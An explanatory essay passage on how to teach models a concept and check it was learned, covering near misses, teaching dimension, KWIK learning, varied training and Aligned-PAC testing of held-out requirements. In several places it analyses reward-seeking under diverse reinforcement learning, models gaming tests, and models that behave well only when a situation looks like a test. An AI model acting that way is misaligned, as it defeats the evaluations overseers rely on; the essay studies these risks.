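These failures support a general objection to stating a concept in words. A model interprets any description through concepts learned from examples, so the description may only move the underdetermination from the task to the words. If a model has learned "true" to mean "what people call true", telling it to give true answers won't stop it from repeating a popular mistake. Adding a definition only adds more words whose meaning is open to the same doubt, as Kripke's sceptic argued about "count".

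A model can also learn a description without applying it to itself. After training on documents about the constitution, Anthropic's models answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what they themselves think. Principles can also conflict or leave cases open. Anthropic found that models settle such conflicts in different ways, because the principles don't provide a clear training signal.

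The objection is weak when a checker enforces a formal specification, because the checker doesn't depend on the model's concepts. Suppose a program for finding the largest number in a list fails on one list in a trillion. Developers would need about three trillion random tests for a 95% chance of catching the error. A specification requiring that no number in the list be larger than the result covers every list, so the verifier will reject any purported proof that the program is correct.

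A statement in ordinary language rules out other interpretations less reliably, but it can still be more useful than further examples. If an annotator thinks Sydney is the capital of Australia, more of their marks can't favour "the true answer" over "the annotator's answer". The sentence "if the annotator is wrong, give the true answer" distinguishes the two directly, and the model was trained on a vast amount of text that uses the word "true" and that this annotator did not influence.

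This can help even if the model's concept of truth is imperfect. If the model takes "true" to mean "what well-informed people would say", and it follows the instruction, it will answer "Canberra". It will still be wrong when well-informed people are mistaken.

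## Which examples convey a concept best, and how can its learning be checked?

Developers usually need examples even after they have stated a concept in words, and some examples rule out many more rival concepts than others. Suppose the concept is "list in ascending order". The list [5,4,3,2,1], labelled "not sorted", breaks the order at every step, so it also fits the wrong rule "a list is sorted if its first number is smaller than its second". The list [1,3,2], with the same label, rules out that rule.

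The list [1,3,2] is a near miss for the concept "sorted", meaning that it would fall under the concept if one thing about it were different. Patrick Winston used near misses in his 1970 work at MIT on a program that learned concepts such as "arch" from arrangements of toy blocks. An arch has two upright blocks with a third lying across them. If the uprights touch, the arrangement isn't an arch, which shows that the gap between them matters. A near miss is most useful next to the case it nearly matches, as in the contrasting pair [1,2,3], "sorted", and [1,3,2], "not sorted". The two lists differ only in their order, so the order must explain the different labels.

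### The fewest examples that are enough

The learner that considered 109 lists of requirements for a good tennis day shows how much a careful choice can save. If the teacher means "warm and humid, whatever the sky and wind", four days are enough:

| Day shown | Label | Lists that still fit |
|---|---|---|
| (none yet) | | 109 |
| Sunny, warm, humid, strong wind | good | 16 |
| Rainy, warm, humid, weak wind | good | 4 |
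| Sunny, cold, humid, strong wind | bad | 2 |
| Sunny, warm, normal humidity, strong wind | bad | 1 |

The good days have different skies and winds, so neither sky nor wind can be a requirement. Each bad day is a near miss that differs from the first good day in one respect. The three days the learner saw earlier left six lists possible, partly because the bad day was both rainy and cold, so the learner couldn't tell which made it bad.

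The teacher needs at least four days to rule out every rival to this concept. Two must be good days with different skies, because if there were only one, that day's sky could still be a requirement. The other two must be a warm day with normal humidity, to rule out "warm" as the whole rule, and a cold, humid day, to rule out "humid". Computer scientists call this minimum number of examples the concept's teaching dimension.

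The saving is larger when there are more attributes. Suppose objects have forty yes/no attributes and the concept requires particular values for ten of them. A teacher needs 12 examples, two positive ones and ten near misses. Each kind of near miss turns up about once in 1,024 random objects, so collecting all ten would take about 3,000 objects on average.

Some concepts take many examples to teach, however well the teacher chooses them. To teach "No day is good for tennis", the teacher has to show all 24 days, because any day left out could be the only good one. If the learner considers all 16,777,216 possible concepts, every concept takes all 24 days, because for any day left out, another concept differs only on that day. Which examples are good therefore depends on the learner's bias, and the teacher has to know which other concepts the learner might adopt.

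### Can people choose such examples?

In *Can Humans Teach Machines to Code?*, Hocquette, Langer and colleagues (2026) asked 39 people, 25 who had studied computer science and 14 with no background in it, to teach a computer six simple functions on lists. For each function, participants read a description and wrote as few input-output examples as they thought necessary, up to ten.

The researchers gave the examples, without the description, to five systems that write programs from examples, including a small language model for code. They tested the programs on 2,000 new cases and kept the best score for each set of examples. The default score was 50%. These are the averages:

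| Function | No computer science background | Computer science background |
|---|---|---|
| Return the last element | 89% | 93% |
| Count the elements | 100% | 94% |
| Add a number at the end | 95% | 95% |
| Return the largest number | 96% | 79% |
| Remove the first k elements | 92% | 66% |
| Decide whether the list is in ascending order | 85% | 74% |

The differences between the two groups were not statistically significant. Most sets of examples scored either 100% or 50%, so a group average of 79% means that a little over half of the sets in that group taught the function.

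An expert who knew how the systems worked wrote a reference set of examples for each of the six functions. Every set scored 100%, with fewer examples than participants gave. For the function that finds the largest number, the expert used three lists, with 0, 12 and 14 elements. Participants gave between six and seven examples on average, and most of their lists had fewer than seven elements.

Two participants' examples of "ascending order" led systems to learn wrong programs. One participant gave [1,2,3,4,5] and [0,0,0,0,1] as sorted, and [5,4,3,2,1] and [1,0,0,0,0] as unsorted. A system learned to check only that the second number was at least as large as the first. From the other participant's examples, a system learned that a list is sorted if its first number is less than 2. Including the near miss [1,3,2] as an unsorted example would have ruled out both rules, because it satisfies each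 of them.

The right examples also depend on which rules are simple for the learner. One participant tried to teach a system "return the last element" with two lists of four numbers, but it learned "return the fourth element", which also fit the lists. The expert needed only one list of six numbers, because "the sixth element" took the system longer to express than "the last element".

Some participants also made mistakes. In 11 sets, every example contained the same error, such as keeping the first k elements instead of removing them. Scores rose when Hocquette and colleagues left out the faulty examples, but stayed below 100% for most functions. Randomly generated lists did at least as well as the participants' lists overall, and significantly better when the systems saw only two examples.

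The evidence that people teach badly is strongest for "ascending order". Only three of the 25 participants with a computer science background taught it perfectly, and none of the 14 without one did. The evidence is weak for counting elements, which all 14 participants without that background taught perfectly. Participants also got no feedback, which a real user would have. A large language model would probably recognise "ascending order" from the same lists because the concept appears so often in its training data. That advantage shrinks when the intended concept is new or differs slightly from a familiar one.

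### Learners that ask

If teachers can't foresee every rival, the learner could look for the rivals itself and ask about them. Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute proposed this in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2016), calling it "inductive ambiguity identification". They illustrated the problem with the story of the tank classifier that had learned to recognise the weather.

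The story is probably a legend. Arbital's *Identifying ambiguous inductions*, an entry on a reference site about AI alignment, tells it with the weather reversed from Yudkowsky's version and counts it among the "old fables in machine learning". Taylor and colleagues took their version from a 1992 account by Dreyfus and Dreyfus, in which the network has to tell Soviet tanks from American ones. They also report a similar case that the computer scientist Tom Dietterich described from his own laboratory. His colleagues had prepared microscope slides of different bugs on different days, and a classifier learned to identify the bugs by the size of the bubbles in their slides.

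Taylor and colleagues discuss a method called KWIK ("knows what it knows") learning, which Li, Littman and Walsh introduced in 2008. The learner keeps every hypothesis that fits the examples so far. It answers only when those hypotheses all give the same answer, and otherwise requests one from a person.

Suppose the candidate rules for the largest-number function are "return the largest number", "return the last element" and "return the larger of the first and last elements". For [2,5,9] they all give 9, so the learner answers 9. For [7,2] they disagree, so it asks, and the answer 7 eliminates "return the last element". For [1,8,2] the remaining two disagree, so it asks again, in effect requesting another near miss that its teacher left out, and the answer 8 leaves only the correct rule.

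Each question eliminates at least one of the N candidates, so the learner asks at most N − 1 questions. It never gives a wrong answer, even if the cases it meets in use differ from those in training. The ordinary PAC guarantee allows some errors and fails under distribution shift.

The learner's candidate hypotheses must include the right one. Considering every possible concept would ensure this, but some of those concepts would always disagree about a new case, so the learner would have to ask about everything. Taylor and colleagues noted that efficient KWIK methods existed only for simple sets of hypotheses, such as small finite ones. A variant that doesn't require a perfect hypothesis can need a number of labels that grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

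Having a classifier ask about borderline cases isn't enough either. In an example from Arbital, a tank classifier has already learned to detect brightness instead of tanks, and it asks its user to label meaningless patterns of medium brightness. The user labels them all "not tanks", so the classifier then counts only very bright pictures as tanks. Its questions locate the boundary of the wrong concept more precisely, when it needed to identify "tank" as another explanation of the labels.

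Training several networks on the same labels and treating their disagreements as a warning is easier to do with large models. D'Amour and colleagues' 50 image classifiers, for example, varied much more on pixelated photographs than on ordinary ones. But networks with the same bias can all make the same mistake. If fifty tank classifiers had all learned to recognize the weather instead of tanks, they would all misclassify a tank photographed in weather unlike that in the training photographs of tanks, and there would be no disagreement to reveal the error.

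### Keeping close to the examples

The same 2016 agenda included the question of how a classifier could learn concepts that exclude very unusual cases. Arbital's *Conservative concept boundary* gives the example of a teacher who says that 3, 5, 13 and 19 fall under a concept and that 4, 14 and 28 don't. "All odd numbers" is simple and fits, but it also includes −1 and 9^999, which are very unlike the examples. "Odd numbers from 3 to 19" includes only nine numbers, and "primes from 3 to 19" only seven. The set {3, 5, 13, 19} is even narrower, but it isn't a simple rule and includes no new numbers. A conservative learner looks for a rule that is both simple and narrow.

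The size principle also favours narrow concepts, but the reason for a conservative boundary is the harm that mistakes can do. In Arbital's example, an AI has seen five burritos and five other objects and has to make a sixth burrito that is safe to eat. The simplest rule that separates the two groups may not exclude poison. Adding a burrito poisoned with botulinum toxin to the negative examples might not teach the AI to avoid ricin, and adding one with ricin might not teach it to avoid radioactive iodine. A narrow rule based on the five good burritos could exclude all three poisons even if nobody had thought of them.

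The rule has to apply to the burrito itself, not to its picture, since a poisoned burrito can look the same as a safe one. Arbital also acknowledges that a powerful optimiser might search within the conservative boundary and find a dangerous case. The rule also rejects good but unusual cases. A coding model with a narrow concept of correct code would reject a correct program written in an unfamiliar way, as the overly narrow tests in SWE-bench Verified did.

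In the comments on the entry, one reader described the proposal as a simple classifier that avoids false positives. The reply was that every classifier is meant to do that, and that this one should stay very close to the positive examples because the training data may be ambiguous in ways its makers don't know. A later comment still described the proposal as a simple classifier with a large penalty for false positives, and suggested that anything new in it would have to come from detecting ambiguity, as in KWIK learning.

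Neither proposal became a standard way of training large models. KWIK's guarantees didn't extend to neural networks, and Arbital's entry offers no algorithm. Developers use a looser version of the first idea when they let a model ask a question or decline a task. For example, letting GPT-5 report a faulty task and stop caused it to game tests far less often. A language model can also list in words what a set of examples might mean, which the tank classifier could not do. One commenter on Arbital's entry about ambiguity had expected this, arguing that a fairly sophisticated reasoner would see the ambiguity, so the open question was whether it would be motivated to ask.

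### More varied examples

Developers can also rule out rivals without identifying them, by varying everything that shouldn't matter. If the tank photographers had worked in random weather, the weather would almost certainly not have matched the label in all 100 pictures. This method doesn't need many examples. If 40 irrelevant yes/no features vary at random, the chance that any of them perfectly predicts the label across 20 examples is about 1 in 13,000.

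This calculation covers only single features, and there are far more combinations of features. It also requires the features to vary, so it doesn't help with a feature that nobody thought to vary. And even fairly varied examples can fail to rule out a rule that is nearly right, as in the maze where the cheese moved around a region near the corner.

Developers of language models can vary the setting, length and wording of the examples and add new kinds of decision. OpenAI trained models by reinforcement learning on realistic situations that called for traits such as truthfulness and a willingness to accept correction, and reported broad improvements on other tests of alignment. Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, repeated the experiment with their own data on OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B. The model improved in subject areas left out of training and on separate alignment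 tests, and it stayed better aligned when prompts told it to play a harmful character. The effect was much weaker on two other open models. Samyani and Jozdien suspect that their data was not good enough for those models, or that newer models had less room to improve.

One objection to broad training is that unusual, high-stakes scenarios tend to look artificial. A model trained on many of them may learn "behave well when the situation looks like a test", which fits every example. Training on more such scenarios can't contradict this rule, and testing on held-out ones won't reveal that the model learned it. With a fixed budget, each added kind of situation also leaves fewer examples for the others.

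### When variety favours reward-seeking

Another objection is that varied training favours whatever works everywhere, which may not be what the developers intended. In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research introduced trait selection decomposition, a mathematical framework for describing which training pressures make a trait more common during reinforcement learning. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward.

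A formula from the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) helps to explain why. If a behaviour appears in a fraction π of a model's attempts, and those attempts score Ā above the average for their task, each batch of training increases the behaviour's weight (on a logarithmic scale) by

Δθ = κη × π × Ā

where κη is a constant of the training recipe. A behaviour therefore spreads faster if it is already common and if it earns more than the alternatives.

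Suppose a useful local habit appears in 10% of attempts in one environment, reward-seeking (reasoning about how to get reward) appears in 1% of attempts in every environment, and both bring the same advantage. With a single environment, the local habit initially grows ten times as fast as reward-seeking. With 100 equally common environments, each with its own local habit, each habit appears in only 0.1% of all attempts, so reward-seeking initially grows ten times as fast as any of them. With ten environments, they grow equally fast at first. If reward-seeking starts out ten times rarer, this takes 100 environments.

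*Physics of RL*, an earlier post, reaches a similar conclusion using a toy model. In the model, even a very rare tendency to seek reward can become dominant if training is diverse enough. The boundary between the cases where it does and those where it doesn't is roughly a straight line on a log-log plot.

Reward-seeking is harder to exclude than other unintended rules. A level with the coin in the middle excludes "go to the right-hand end", because following that rule no longer earns the reward. No training environment can exclude "do whatever earns the reward", because a model that follows it successfully gets the reward in every environment. In terms of teaching dimension, no number of rewarded examples is enough to exclude it.

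Variety need not make a model seek reward. "Do what the person who set the task wants" also works across environments, as long as the rewards are accurate. *Optimisation over non-stationary distributions creates weirder minds* argues that developers could use the same pressure to select good traits, by making those traits useful in every kind of training. The evidence from real models is also mixed. Højmark and colleagues found that reward-seeking rose in o3, but the blogger vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, did not find the same rise in the open model Olmo 3.

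### Holding back whole requirements

Developers can't be sure which rule varied training will produce, so they need to check the result. Held-out examples from the training source won't expose a wrong rule that works throughout that source. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Alignment via Generalization*, therefore propose holding back whole requirements. Their framework, Aligned-PAC learning, extends PAC learning from unseen examples to unseen requirements.

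A requirement has three parts: a loss ℓ that scores the model on a case, a distribution D that supplies the cases, and a threshold τ for the highest acceptable average loss. The model h meets the requirement if

E[ℓ(h, x)] ≤ τ, for x drawn from D

For a coding model, one requirement might be that at most 1% of its programs give a wrong output on ordinary inputs. Another might set the same limit for empty or very long inputs, and a third might be that at most 2% of its patches change files unrelated to the task. The developers train on some requirements and test on others from the same population. They aim to minimise the probability that the model violates a randomly chosen requirement.

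Separate thresholds for common and rare cases prevent good performance in the common ones from hiding failures in the rare ones. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua use the example of a self-driving car that learns to imitate human drivers. Suppose hazards make up 1% of cases. Model A fails in 0.5% of ordinary cases and 50% of hazards, for an average failure rate of about 1%. Model B fails in 2% of ordinary cases and 1% of hazards, for an average of about 2%. A has the better average, but if the maximum failure rate is 5% for each kind of case, B meets both limits and A exceeds the one for hazards.

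### What 4,200 examples can certify

Theorem 4 of the paper gives a simple test for a finished model. The developers draw n new requirements at random and k new examples for each. They accept the model only if its average loss on the k examples is within the threshold for every requirement. The losses have to lie between 0 and 1, and the test uses three settings:

- ε is the share of requirements that the model may seriously violate.
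- γ is the margin that makes a violation serious, so a serious violation is an average loss above τ + γ.
- δ is the largest acceptable chance of passing a model that seriously violates more than a share ε.

The numbers needed, each rounded up, are

k = ln 2 / (2γ²) and n = 2 ln(1/δ) / ε

With γ = 0.1, k is 0.693/0.02 = 34.7, which rounds up to 35 examples. With ε = δ = 0.05, n is 2 × 2.996/0.05 = 119.8, which rounds up to 120 requirements. The whole test takes 120 × 35 = 4,200 examples.

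To see why this is enough, suppose a model seriously violates more than 5% of requirements. By a standard inequality, the chance that 35 examples fail to reveal a serious violation is at most e^(−2 × 35 × 0.01), or just under 50%. Each requirement drawn therefore has at least a 5% × 50% = 2.5% chance of revealing a serious violation. The chance that none of the 120 does so is at most 0.975^120, or about 4.8%, which is below the 5% limit.

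The test doesn't have to judge each requirement reliably, so 35 examples are enough. It works for a model of any size, however developers trained it. But they have to finish the model before they draw the requirements. If the model fails and they adjust it, they need new requirements for the next test, because the old ones have influenced the model.

A model that seriously violates more than 5% of requirements has at most a 5% chance of passing. This does not mean that a model that passes has a 95% chance of being good. An acceptable model may still seriously violate up to 5% of requirements and slightly exceed the threshold on all the others. If only one requirement in 10,000 covers a catastrophic failure, it has a 1.2% chance of being among the 120.

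The test can also reject acceptable models. Suppose the threshold for every requirement is a 10% failure rate, so a model may fail at most 3 of the 35 examples for each. A model that fails 1% of the time on every requirement has about a 95% chance of passing the whole test. At 2% the chance falls to about 54%, and a model that fails 10% of the time has almost no chance of passing all 120 requirements.

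Stricter guarantees need more requirements and more examples. Reducing ε to 0.01 raises the number of requirements to 600. Reducing γ to 0.01 raises the number of examples for each requirement to 3,466, because that number grows in proportion to 1/γ².

Measuring how much worse a model does on new requirements than on the ones it trained on takes even more data. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua measure this gap using the square of the amount by which the loss exceeds the threshold. Their simplest method requires 14,023 new requirements and 560,920 examples to estimate the gap to within 0.05 with 95% confidence. With a more elaborate method, the number of examples grows more slowly as precision increases, and they prove that no method can achieve slower growth in the worst case.

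### Where the requirements come from

The certificate applies only to the population of requirements that the developers sample. A thousand near-copies of one requirement leave most of the concept unchecked, and kinds of requirement that appear more often count for more. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua suggest that an AI agent could write requirements and look for missing ones, but warn that it might overlook the same things as the model under test.

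Mistaken marks also remain a problem. If one annotator's answers determine the loss in all the requirements, a model that gives those answers, including the mistaken "Sydney", will pass them all. Requirements marked by independent measurements or later outcomes would expose the mistakes, but only on questions where such checks exist. The theorem also assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as it would on the same kinds of case in use. A model that recognises tests and behaves well only during them violates this assumption and can pass every requirement.

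It is also unclear how many requirements a model has to train on before it meets unseen ones. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua describe a training method that gives extra weight to requirements the model still violates. Under strong assumptions, including that some model can meet all the requirements by a margin, the method produces a combination of models that meets all the training requirements, but it doesn't guarantee that the combination will meet new ones.

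If the number of possible models is finite and developers can measure each average loss exactly, the ordinary PAC bound applies, with requirements in place of examples. For about a million possible models and ε = δ = 0.05, 338 training requirements would be enough. For a network with a billion 16-bit weights, the same formula gives about 220 billion requirements. Real models may need far fewer, since their bias towards simple rules makes ordinary PAC bounds much too high, but nobody has derived a useful figure for them.
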